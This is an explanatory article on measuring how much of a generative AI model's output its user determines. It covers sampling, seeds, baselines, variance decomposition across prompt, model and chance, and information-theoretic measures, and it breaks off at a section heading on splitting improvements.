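# Measuring how much of an AI model's output is determined by its user

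## What it means for a user to determine an output

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. The prompt is everything the user supplies in the request, including images and pasted documents, and the output is what the model returns. A prompt rarely determines the output completely. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about autumn gets a length, form, mood and closing line they didn't specify, and may get quite different ones by asking again. People who argue about who wrote such a poem, or who is responsible for it, need some idea of how much of it comes from the user. Researchers have proposed several numbers that might provide this, but they measure different things.

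### From prompt to output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, distinguish this model, which stays fixed unless someone trains it further, from the procedure that produces text with it. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and these two steps repeat until the output is complete. After the word "Harry", one run may continue with "Potter" and another with "Truman", with the same model.

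The model usually picks each token by a random draw, which researchers call sampling. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For example, an output of three tokens that each have a probability of 1/2 has a probability of 1/8.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026, gives an introduction). It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. Three candidate tokens at 60, 30 and 10 percent become roughly 47, 33 and 19 percent at a temperature of 2, and 78, 20 and 2 percent at a temperature of 0.5. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that a different temperature effectively means a different language model. Greedy decoding removes the draw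 by always taking the most probable token. The same prompt should then always yield the same output, but it may not, because the parallel hardware that runs large models introduces small numerical differences.

Most image models introduce randomness at the start. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt, to produce a picture. Other models build the picture token by token (*Balancing Image Compression and Generation with Bootstrapped Tokenization*, 2026). In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) split ten samples of noise into coarse, medium and fine components, recombined them in all 1,000 possible ways, and generated an image from each combination with the same prompt, "A photo of a colorful bird". The images grouped by their coarse component, which set their layout and colours.

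A number called the seed fixes the noise, so anyone who reuses the seed gets the same noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) generated about 46 million pictures with two diffusion models and trained a classifier to identify which of 1,024 seeds was used for each picture. The classifier was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The seed's effect can persist even when the subject changes. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share broad visual and spatial features.

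### Who shapes the result

The developer shapes outputs through training. The operator, the company or person who builds a product on the model, shapes them through a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's messages. Lawfare quotes the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5, which includes an instruction to leave out bullet points and headers when a person asks for minimal formatting. Developers acknowledge this division of roles in their own documents. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose wishes Claude has to weigh. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then operators', then users', and let operators and users override most of its guidelines.

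Users contribute more than the prompt. They can generate ten versions and keep one, and they can rewrite what they keep. A measure based only on the prompt leaves out this selection and editing.

Chance determines the rest of the output, though companies largely decide how much randomness to allow. The closed models tested in *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) do not let users change the temperature when the model reasons before answering. The same researchers note that commercial image generators often have a language model expand the user's short prompt into a detailed caption, so the image model works from words the user never wrote. These influences are hard to separate from outside. As *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) observes, people use a service that combines training,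 default settings and system prompt behind one interface, and several companies keep their system prompts private.

When a request leaves a feature of the output open, the model falls back on a default, which is whatever it tends to produce there. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from three companies to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study they re-examine, includes cases in which a model gives the river again when the request is reworded. In these cases the user specified a metaphor about time, and the model supplied the river. Users can make the default less common by adding instructions. Across twelve topics, telling the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models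 would write, cut the share of the most common idea from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers in which Schaeffer and colleagues could identify an idea.

A model's defaults can make its outputs consistent even where the user left the choice open, so consistency is a poor guide to what the user determined. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports on short programming tasks whose descriptions left the intended behaviour open. For between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of these tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, all ten attempts produced equivalent programs. Someone who saw only the ten matching programs could wrongly conclude that the request had determined the answer. Defaults also change without notice. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o released about three months apart. When the prompt did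 not ask for text that readers could skim, the newer version was 48 percent less likely to produce it.

### Influence and control

A user influences an output when a change in their input changes it, whether or not they could foresee how. Control also requires that the user can aim at a result and reliably get it. For example, typing a string of nonsense letters before a request for a poem may change the whole poem, so the user has influenced it. But the letters don't give the user control, because someone who wanted a sadder poem wouldn't know which ones to type.

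Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, tested something similar with lists instead of poems. They asked a model 100 questions, such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors", 100 times each. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the median question produced 18 distinct answers across all runs, and 35 when a random string such as "askfjiwubrc" was placed in front. The string clearly affected the answers, but it gave the user no control over which actors appeared. The size of the effect depends on the model, since putting random words in front of the same questions raised the number of distinct answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 16 to 18.

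Geng and colleagues have a language model list the options for each decision in a piece of writing, such as the setting of a story, and use an external random number generator to choose among them. The stories still vary under greedy decoding. Because the model then makes no random draws, every difference between two stories comes from the instructions it receives. A measure of influence alone would attribute all the variation to those instructions, even though no person chose any of the settings.

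Influence can become control when people learn to understand what they are changing. Cohen and colleagues say that noise gives users so little command over an image because nobody can foresee the picture by looking at the noise. They therefore replace the coarse component of the noise with that of a rough colour sketch. The finished picture then follows the sketch's layout and colours, so users can choose both by painting them.

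A user can also control an output when the wording of the prompt hardly matters. Herbold and Lemmerich give the example of a person who wants to know the capital of Scotland and may type a full question or just "capital scotland". If the model answers "Edinburgh" to both, it shows low prompt sensitivity, meaning that its output changes little when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Low sensitivity helps this user get the answer with either wording.

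Developers, too, can influence an output without controlling it. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used a set of examples to train a model to follow instructions. One example contained a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. When asked afterwards for a metaphor about time, the model never used the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48 percent of its answers. The researchers had to repeat the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data before the model adopted it. They infer that the preference for rivers goes back to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developer caused this preference by training the model, but quite possibly without anyone having wanted it.

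### Variance, surprisal and entropy

Variance measures how widely a numerical feature spreads around its average. It is the average of the squared distances between each output's value and that average. Suppose one prompt yields poems of 10 and 14 lines on two runs, and another yields poems of 20 and 24. The overall average is 17 lines and the variance is 29. If every poem had exactly the average length for its own prompt, 12 or 22 lines, the variance would be 25. The remaining 4 comes from sampling, which makes runs of the same prompt differ. In this tiny sample, the choice of prompt therefore accounts for 25/29 of the variance in length, or about 86 percent.

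That figure is for length and for these two prompts. Measuring another feature of the same poems could give a very different figure. When Haase and colleagues asked twelve models for uses for a plastic bottle, the choice among ten prompts explained 36.43 percent of the variance in the originality of the ideas but only 4.22 percent of the variance in the number of ideas per answer.

The surprisal of a single output is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the output's probability, measured in bits. An output with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, as much as the result of three fair coin tosses, while a certain output carries none. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add, and three tokens with a probability of 1/2 each contribute 3 bits in total. Surprisal measures only improbability, so a line of gibberish can carry more bits than a good line of verse.

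Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the model might produce, with each output weighted by its probability. Eight equally likely outputs give an entropy of 3 bits. One output with a probability of 1/2 and four with 1/8 each give 2 bits, because the model is easier to predict. Entropy suits features that have no numerical scale, such as the choice of metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues convert it into an effective number of metaphors, where a value of 3 means as much variety as three equally common metaphors. Among the 617 answers that used a single comparison for time, the effective number was 1.86.

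### Four questions in one

Someone who asks how far the user determined an output may have any of four questions in mind.

| Question | What the researcher compares | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much do outputs vary with the prompt? | Many outputs from different prompts, with repeated runs of each | A share of the variance |
| Can users reach their goals? | What users wanted and what they got | A success rate, or a distance from the target |
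| How much of one output's information did the user supply? | The output's surprisal with and without the user's input | A fraction |
| Which part of the input caused a given statement? | The output with and without that part | A score for each part |

The question about variation concerns a whole collection of prompts, so it can't be answered from a single exchange. The question about goals concerns steerability, which is how well users can get the outputs they want from among those a model can produce. Answering it requires a record of what the user wanted, and a prompt is an imperfect record of that. A model whose outputs changed greatly with every added comma would show a lot of variation but might still frustrate its users.

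For the question about information, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that can be called the human contribution ratio, the fraction of an output's surprisal that disappears once the user's input is known. If a model would produce a sentence with probability 1/1,024 without the user's input and 1/8 given the user's prompt, the sentence's surprisal falls from 10 bits to 3, so the ratio is 0.7. The ratio does not depend on whether the user intended the sentence.

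Attribution addresses the last question by scoring the parts of an input according to their effect on one particular output. For example, if a summary of a pasted report contains a wrong date, one can delete a sentence from the report, rerun the request several times, and check whether the wrong date still appears. Measures of variation, information and attribution compare outputs under different inputs, whereas a measure of steerability compares the output with the user's goal. When the prompt and the model interact to produce an output, there may be no single correct way to divide it into shares attributable to each.

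Decisions about authorship depend on the questions about goals and information. Xie and colleagues consider the extreme cases easy: a writer who has a model polish a finished document is still its author, and a person who has a model turn a few uninformative words into pages of text has conceived little of it. Universities and copyright offices have to decide the cases in between, and the legal tests rely heavily on control.

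Copyright infringement raises a different difficulty. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging infringement by generative AI, and a growing number concern outputs. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" under greedy decoding, it continued with the text of the first Harry Potter novel, word for word. The user's fragment prompted the output, but the sentences came from the model's weights. A court deciding who copied the book needs to distinguish the user's influence from the source of the text.

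The user, the operator and the developer can all share blame for a harm. Yang and colleagues describe a travel adviser whose system prompt asks for a friendly tone and personal recommendations but does not mention visas. A traveller who requests a week in China may receive an attractive itinerary, book it, and be unable to enter the country. The traveller did not ask about visas, the operator did not require a reminder, and the developer's training produced a default that left it out. The harm comes from the missing visa reminder, and deleting parts of the input one by one would not find its cause.

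## Choosing the comparison before measuring

Suppose someone types "Write a melancholy poem about autumn", and a researcher wants to calculate what percentage of the result that person determined. The researcher first has to choose a feature of the poem to measure, an alternative input to compare the prompt with, a set of prompts and models to study, and the settings to keep fixed. These choices can greatly change the percentage, even when the poem and the model stay the same.

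### The feature of the output

Replacing "autumn" with "the sea" will almost always change the poem's topic but may not change its rhyme scheme, so the user's share is large for topic and may be small for form. For quality, the share also depends on who scores the poems, because two judges with different tastes can produce different shares from the same poems.

The choice of which feature to measure matters most when only one detail of an output is a problem. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a mayor, and the model adds a criminal conviction that never happened. The user chose the subject, but that doesn't show where the conviction came from. To find out, a researcher has to record whether the conviction appears instead of scoring the whole biography.

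Researchers can also record the same feature coarsely or finely. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 95 to 85 percent after an edit to the prompt. Counting changed answers would show no effect, because "yes" is still the more likely answer. In the paper's experiments, comparing probabilities detected effects far more readily than counting answers.

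### The baseline

The baseline is the alternative input that the researcher compares with the actual one. Suppose the autumn poem ends with an image of an empty orchard, and the model produces that ending with probability 1/64 given the user's prompt, which is a surprisal of 6 bits. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the human contribution ratio, the fraction of the surprisal that the user's input removes, depends on the baseline.

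| Baseline | Probability of the ending | Surprisal | Bits the user's prompt removes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits | 14 | 0.70 |
| "Write a poem" | 1/4,096 | 12 bits | 6 | 0.50 |
| "Write a poem about autumn" | 1/256 | 8 bits | 2 | 0.25 |

Suppose a user asks for a melancholy poem about autumn. If the baseline is no prompt, the user's contribution includes asking for a poem. If the baseline is a bland prompt such as "Write a poem", only "melancholy" and "autumn" count. If it is another user's request for an autumn poem, only "melancholy" counts. This last baseline suits a dispute between two users over who contributed something distinctive, while the first suits someone asking whether the poem would exist without the user. A researcher who chooses "no prompt" also has to decide whether to keep the operator's system prompt.

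A baseline can also show how much an output changes after any edit at all. Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When the researchers left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the model is especially sensitive to gender. Without the baseline, the 14.9 percent would have looked like evidence that gender affects its diagnoses.

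One recommended baseline is a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens as the edit under study, because larger edits can be expected to cause larger changes in the output. Two other baselines are putting an irrelevant sentence in front of the prompt, and running the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much sampling alone alters the answer. Some effects remain after comparison with these baselines, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

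The choice of baseline also underlies a dispute about how alike AI outputs are. *Artificial Hivemind* converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means the same and values near 0 mean unrelated. Answers from one model to the same prompt typically had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.11 for answers to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A similarity of 0.8 looks extraordinary next to the first baseline but much less so next to the second, because any two answers to one prompt share a topic, and usually a format and a tone.

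Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt. Some convergence remains, since the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated answers as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. The best comparison would be with people answering the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this in a small pilot but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

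### The population of prompts and models

A share of variance also depends on which prompts and models the researcher includes. Suppose a researcher tests two prompts on two models. One prompt raises the score by 1 point and the other lowers it by 1, and the two models differ in the same way. Prompts and models each contribute a variance of 1, so each explains 50 percent of the total. If the researcher replaces the prompts with one that raises the score by 3 points and one that lowers it by 3, the variance from prompts becomes 9 and the total becomes 10. Prompts then explain 90 percent of the variance and models 10 percent, even though the models still differ by 2 points.

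In Haase and colleagues' study of uses for a plastic bottle, the choice of prompt explained far more of the variance in originality than in the number of ideas. The ten prompts included one that gave the model a highly creative persona and one with random spelling errors. If all ten had differed only in spelling, the choice of prompt would probably have explained much less of the variance in originality. The researchers point out that the prompts did not address the number of ideas. Asking for five ideas, or fifty, would very likely have changed the number a lot, so the prompts' small effect on it here doesn't show that users can't control it.

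Researchers must decide how much weight to give each prompt. Geneticists face the same problem when they estimate how much genes and environments contribute to differences in a trait. *Diversity and its causes* lists three options: equal weights, weights based on the researcher's interests, or the frequencies that history has produced. For prompts, the last option would mean sampling from records of real use. The resulting share would describe what users do now and would change as their habits change. A deliberately varied set of prompts is better for finding out what users could do if they tried.

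A study can't measure the influence of anything it keeps fixed. In the earlier example of poem lengths, the prompt explained 86 percent of the variance and sampling explained the rest. Without random draws, the prompt would have explained all of the variance. Similarly, a study that uses one system prompt throughout can't attribute any variance to the operator. A study may also measure some influences together. Haase and colleagues ran each model with its provider's default settings, so the share they report for models includes the effect of those settings.

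### When prompt and model interact

So far the effects of prompt and model have been additive, but often they aren't. In the next example, two models respond to two prompts in opposite ways.

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both prompts average 5, so the average effect of the prompt is zero, and so is the average effect of the model. All the variance comes from the interaction, which is the part that the separate effects of prompt and model don't explain. A researcher who reported only the average effects would wrongly conclude that prompts make no difference, when switching prompts changes the score by 6 points whichever model is used.

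The result also changes with the mix of models. If model A handles 90 percent of requests, prompt P averages 2.6 and prompt Q averages 7.4. The choice of prompt then explains 64 percent of the variance, and the interaction between prompt and model explains the other 36 percent. With model A alone, the prompt explains all of the variance. Each model's response to each prompt stays the same under all these changes.

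In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin used this kind of case to argue that dividing variance is different from dividing causes. If two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man prepares the mortar and his partner sets the bricks in it, comparing the volumes of the two materials would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. Researchers instead ask how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes, but this is a different question, and its answer holds only for the population studied.

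Lewontin showed that removing a source of variation can increase the total. Suppose model C scores 5 on both prompts, P and Q, while model D scores 1 on P and 9 on Q. With both models in equal use, the variance is 8. If a company drops model C, so that the choice of model no longer varies, the variance doubles to 16. Dropping model D instead would reduce it to zero. The original shares are not enough to predict either result, because the researcher needs to know how each model responds to each prompt.

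Lewontin allowed one exception, for effects that are perfectly additive. In that case, switching prompts moves the score by the same amount on every model, and the size of that effect doesn't depend on the mix. The percentages can still change, as they did when the prompts in the earlier example moved the score by 3 points instead of 1, but the researcher can recalculate them from the separate effects.

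The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988) starts with a case in which dividing causes makes sense. Gravity and electricity both act on a particle, and we can ask which contributes more to its acceleration. Physical laws give the force from each source, and the forces add, so we can answer by examining that particle and its surroundings rather than a population of particles. Unlike gravity or electricity, a prompt has no separate effect to add, because it produces no text without a model.

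### Shares for a stated population

Philosophers still disagree about how much this criticism rules out. The debate is mostly about heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, most philosophers of biology consider heritability estimates misleading about the genetic causes of human traits, though several defend them. Northcott extends Lewontin's criticism and argues that analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength.

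*Heritability, causal influence and locality* (Bourrat, 2019) defends a more limited causal reading of heritability. Bourrat imagines four genotypes, of which only the fourth raises the risk of skin cancer. In a population where nobody has the fourth genotype, genetic differences don't affect the risk, and heritability is zero. In another population, where a third of the people have it, heritability is positive. Each figure correctly describes what genetic differences do in its own population. Many accepted causal claims in biology and the social sciences also depend on background conditions, so Bourrat argues that rejecting heritability for this reason would mean rejecting those claims too.

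This reply works for some questions about AI. A company could reasonably use a variance share to measure how much of the variation in its chatbot's answers is associated with differences between its current users' prompts, provided it doesn't assume that the number will stay the same after the next model update. But the reply doesn't help with a single poem, because Bourrat's figures concern differences across a population, and Lewontin's objection to dividing one result between interacting causes still applies.

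Lewontin preferred what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. Defenders of heritability reply that nobody can produce one for complex human traits, since researchers can't raise the same person in many environments. AI researchers, however, can run the same prompt on many models, and Haase and colleagues ran all 120 combinations of their prompts and models 100 times each. No such table can cover every prompt a user might type, but for those it does cover, readers can use it to recalculate the shares for a different mix and to see interactions that a single percentage would hide.

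### Unique, shared and joint information

Variance can be calculated only for numerical scores. For other features, such as the language or topic of an answer, researchers can use mutual information, which is the average reduction, in bits, in uncertainty about the output from learning an input. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) divides the information that two inputs provide into unique, shared and joint parts.

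Suppose a program tosses two fair coins and prints "yes" if they match and "no" if they don't. Its output has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who sees only one coin still has a 50 percent chance of guessing the output, so neither coin alone provides any information about it. Someone who sees both coins knows the output, so the whole bit is joint information, which Williams and Beer call synergy. The same is true of models A and B, because whether the score is 2 or 8 depends only on how the prompt and model are paired. When every pairing is used equally often, neither the prompt nor the model alone gives any information about the score.

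Two sources can also provide the same information. Suppose a user and an operator always request the same language, French in half of all conversations and English in the other half. Either request is enough to predict the language of the answer, so that one bit of information is shared. If only the user's request varied and the model always followed it, the bit would be unique to the user.

A researcher can measure how much information the first input provides about the output, how much the second provides, and how much both provide together. The information from each input alone is its unique part plus the shared part, and the information from both is the sum of all four parts: two unique, one shared and one joint. Three measurements can't determine four unknowns, so the researcher needs a rule for one of them. Williams and Beer propose one for the shared part. For each possible output,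 they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two inputs provide about it, then average over all the outputs.

This rule gives the expected answers for the coins and the languages, but it can give strange ones in other cases. Suppose the program prints the results of both coins instead of comparing them. The output now has 2 bits, and each coin reveals a different one, so we would expect each coin to provide 1 unique bit. But the rule compares only how much information each coin provides, not which information. Because each coin provides 1 bit about every output, the rule counts 1 bit as shared and the other as joint. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's rule does not fully capture what it means for information to be shared, and proposes another. It also notes a lack of agreement about how best to measure the shared and joint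 parts.

A researcher could still split the joint bit in half, as Shapley values would, and report that each coin determined 50 percent of the output. That figure would come from the splitting rule, since neither coin alone provides any information about the result.

### Contributions that never vary

Suppose every model in a study answers every prompt in grammatical English. Grammar then has no variance to divide and adds nothing to the models' share for any other feature, even though the output would be unreadable without it. If the researcher added a model with random weights, which would produce gibberish, the choice of model would explain nearly all the variance in grammar. Lewontin noticed the same problem in genetics, where a small genetic share can mean either that genes hardly affect a trait or that everyone in the population has the same version of genes that affect it strongly.

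Comparing models doesn't reveal what training contributes when all the models have learned the same thing. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that two models from the Qwen family gave the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If all the models in a study always gave identical responses to the same prompt, the choice of model would explain none of the variance. A study could therefore find that prompts explain 90 percent of the variance in some feature even though the models wrote every sentence.

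A user's contribution can also go unmeasured. Haase and colleagues ended all ten prompts with the same instruction to use JSON, a standard format for structured data. This instruction determined the format of the answers, but because it never varied, it added nothing to the prompt's share. To measure its effect, they would have had to run some prompts without it.

### What a report must state

The claim that the user determined 60 percent of an output has no clear meaning by itself. To interpret it, readers need to know which feature was measured and how it was scored, the baseline, the prompts and models used and the weight of each, and everything that was kept fixed, including the system prompt and the model version. They also need to know whether interaction was reported separately or divided among the factors, and if it was divided, by what rule.

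The originality result from Haase and colleagues is an example of a measurement with a clearly specified comparison. It covers ten equally weighted prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and twelve models at their default settings in December 2025. The choice of prompt explained about 36 percent of the variance in an automated originality score, with the interaction between prompt and model counted separately.

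## Dividing variation among prompt, model and chance

To measure how much outputs vary with the prompt, a researcher has to separate the prompt's effect from the effects of the model and chance. The standard method is a crossed design, in which the researcher gives every prompt to every model many times, scores the outputs, and divides the variance of the scores among its sources. Haase and colleagues used this design in their study of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on each of 12 models, for a total of 12,000 outputs.

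### One equation for every score

The study treats each score as a sum of five terms:

Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

Y is the score of one output, and the small letters identify the model (m), the prompt (p) and the run (r) that produced it. Originality scores range from 1 to 5. The table shows the terms for Grok 4.1 with a persona prompt, which tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet, calculated from the paper's averages.

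| Term | Meaning | Grok 4.1 with the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average over all models and prompts | 3.62 |
| αₘ | Distance of the model's average from μ | +0.10 |
| βₚ | Distance of the prompt's average from μ | +0.27 |
| (αβ)ₘₚ | Interaction: distance of the pairing's average from μ + αₘ + βₚ | +0.40 |
| εₘₚᵣ | Distance of a single run from the pairing's average | Different in every run |

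If the effects of model and prompt added up, Grok 4.1 would average 3.99 with this prompt, but it averaged 4.39. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 3.51, 0.21 less than addition would predict. The prompt helped Grok far more than Llama, and the interaction term measures this difference.

A mixed-effects model treats the effects of models, prompts and pairings as random draws from distributions centred on zero, and estimates the variance of each distribution. It is called "mixed" because it combines these random terms with a fixed one, μ. The variances of the four random terms add up to the total variance, so each can be stated as a percentage of it.

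The estimate also corrects for chance. Two equally good prompts will usually have slightly different averages after a few runs. With n runs per pairing, chance alone gives the pairings' averages a variance equal to the run variance divided by n, and the method subtracts this amount. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a similar design with simulated data. When every pairing has the same number of runs, an ordinary analysis of variance gives the same values as the mixed model. The mixed model can also handle missing outputs, which is useful because some outputs usually fail. Haase and colleagues lost 130 to timeouts in their scoring service.

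### The plastic bottle results

An automated system scored the originality of every idea, and each answer received the average score of its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas in each answer, a measure that psychologists call fluency.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of prompt and model | 12.07% | 10.83% |
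| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The paper does not state the interaction's share for the number of ideas. The 10.83 percent is what the other three shares leave over.

Three prompts produced most of the prompt's effect on originality. The plain request averaged 3.49, while the persona prompt averaged 3.89, a prompt suggesting fields to draw on, such as art and survival, 3.88, and one telling the model to avoid generic ideas 3.81. The other six, which included a worked example, an instruction to think step by step and several small rewordings, averaged between 3.46 and 3.63. Without the three highest-scoring prompts, the variance between the prompts' averages would have been more than 85 percent smaller.

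Prompts account for a negligible share of the variance in the number of ideas, as Haase and colleagues say, but the persona prompt cut the average answer from about 58 ideas to about 20. The share is small because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so the models with the longest lists dominate it. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per answer, while each of the other ten models averaged fewer than 50. A drop from 13 ideas to 10, as with Gemini 3 Pro, adds very little to the variance by comparison.

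The scoring also affects the result. Because an answer's originality is an average, one brilliant idea among 150 ordinary ones barely raises it. Longer ideas tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.35. When the researchers adjusted for length, Gemini 3 Pro stayed in first place, but a reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B rose from sixth to third.

### When the user cannot change the model

Many users have no choice of model, for example because their employer provides only one. For them αₘ is a constant and contributes no variance. The interaction still contributes variance, because changing the prompt on a single model changes both βₚ and (αβ)ₘₚ. Haase and colleagues do not report shares for this situation, but we can calculate them from their figures.

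Removing the model's 40.94 percent of the variation in originality leaves 59.06 percent. Prompt and interaction together make up 48.50 points of that, or about 82 percent, and chance differences between repeated runs make up the other 18 percent. For the number of ideas, removing the model's share leaves 48.75 percent. Prompt and interaction make up 15.05 points of that, or about 31 percent, and chance makes up the other 69 percent. So a user with one model had most of the influence over how original the answers were, at least among these ten prompts, and much less over how many ideas they contained.

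These figures are averages over twelve models, and individual models differ widely, so the averages may not show how much prompts matter for a particular model. The paper gives the mean and spread of scores for every pairing, so the same calculation can be done for each model separately. The choice of prompt explains about 91 percent of the variance in originality for Grok 4.1, but only about 40 percent for Mistral Nemo, a small model whose averages hardly changed between prompts. For the number of ideas, it explains about 78 percent for GPT 5.2 and 23 percent for GPT 5.1. Those two models come from the same company and write lists of similar average length, but GPT 5.1 is much less consistent and accounts for about 60 percent of all the run-to-run variance in the number of ideas.

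### Why one run per prompt is not enough

Given the plain request, GPT 5.1 listed 216 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of 132. Two runs of that prompt could easily differ by more than 100 ideas. A researcher who ran the original and a reworded version once each might mistake such a gap for an effect of the rewording.

A study with only one run per pairing cannot separate ε from the interaction. If it also has only one model, it cannot separate ε from the prompt effect either. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark that alters the wording of test questions, treats its figure for the prompt as an upper bound where outputs involve random draws, because the figure includes run-to-run variation.

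Another approach measures the effects of wording and chance in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tests models on survey questions under ten random seeds with the wording fixed, then under 30 wordings at a temperature of zero. A temperature of zero largely removes randomness, so the variation in the second experiment mostly reflects the wording. But this result describes the models at a temperature of zero, and people mostly use models at higher temperatures.

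Even with many runs, ε includes more than the random draw. Haase and colleagues note that their figure may include the effects of server load and unannounced changes to a model. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that in image generation, the same prompt and seed can produce different pictures depending on the graphics chip, the numerical precision and the number of requests the server processes together. When the server handled one request at a time, a rerun reproduced the picture exactly for every model and precision tested. Part of what a study records as chance may therefore result from the operator's choices.

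The seed has a large effect on images. For 1,000 prompts, *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) compares an original image with one made using a new seed and one made with a single style term replaced. The new seed changed the image more on every measure used. But one style term is a small part of a prompt, and replacing the subject would very likely have had a much larger effect.

### The subject of the request

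All ten of Haase and colleagues' prompts ask for uses for a plastic bottle, so the 36.43 percent measures the effect of how someone asks, but not of what they ask for. Outside an experiment, the choice of subject is often the user's largest contribution. If a user asks for a wedding speech, for example, any of the twelve models will write one.

Newer studies that vary the content of the request reach very different results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed answers to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Differences between the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance, the wording of the instructions for 2.7 percent, the choice of model for 6.7 percent, and the interaction between model and question for 10.5 percent. These are shares of the variance in an average score.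 Averaging removes most of the run-to-run variation, so chance would account for a larger share of the variance in single answers. Because the score records only whether an answer is right, the 80 percent mainly reflects that some questions are harder than others. This difficulty influences the output but gives the user hardly any control over it.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses seven models to rate the same texts on several qualities. On average, only 34.4 percent of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the texts. The rest came from some models giving higher ratings overall and from models disagreeing about particular texts. So someone who submits a document for rating may determine less of the result than the company that chose the model. The MMLU results probably differ because exam questions have correct answers on which good models agree.

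Disagreement between models also affects studies that use a model to score responses. When Messing had three models judge whether chatbot responses were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance. Haase and colleagues used one scoring system throughout, so their analysis can't show how much the shares would change under a different one.

Ten prompts are also too few to represent everything people might type. Haase and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval of 35.82 to 37.14 percent for the prompt's share of the variation in originality. They calculated it by resampling the runs within each pairing, so it reflects only the uncertainty from the limited number of runs. If the ten prompts were instead treated as a random sample from a large population of prompts with normally distributed effects, the true prompt variance could, by the textbook formula, be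 anywhere from about half the estimate to more than three times it. If the other variances stayed the same, the prompt's share could be as low as 21 percent or as high as 66. Kishore's simulated study has the same weakness. It uses four prompts, and the interval for its estimated prompt variance of 0.053 runs from 0.016 to 0.996.

More runs of the same prompts would not fix this. A researcher with a fixed budget will usually learn more about the prompt's share of the variation by adding prompts and running each one fewer times.

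### Splitting an improvement between users and a better model

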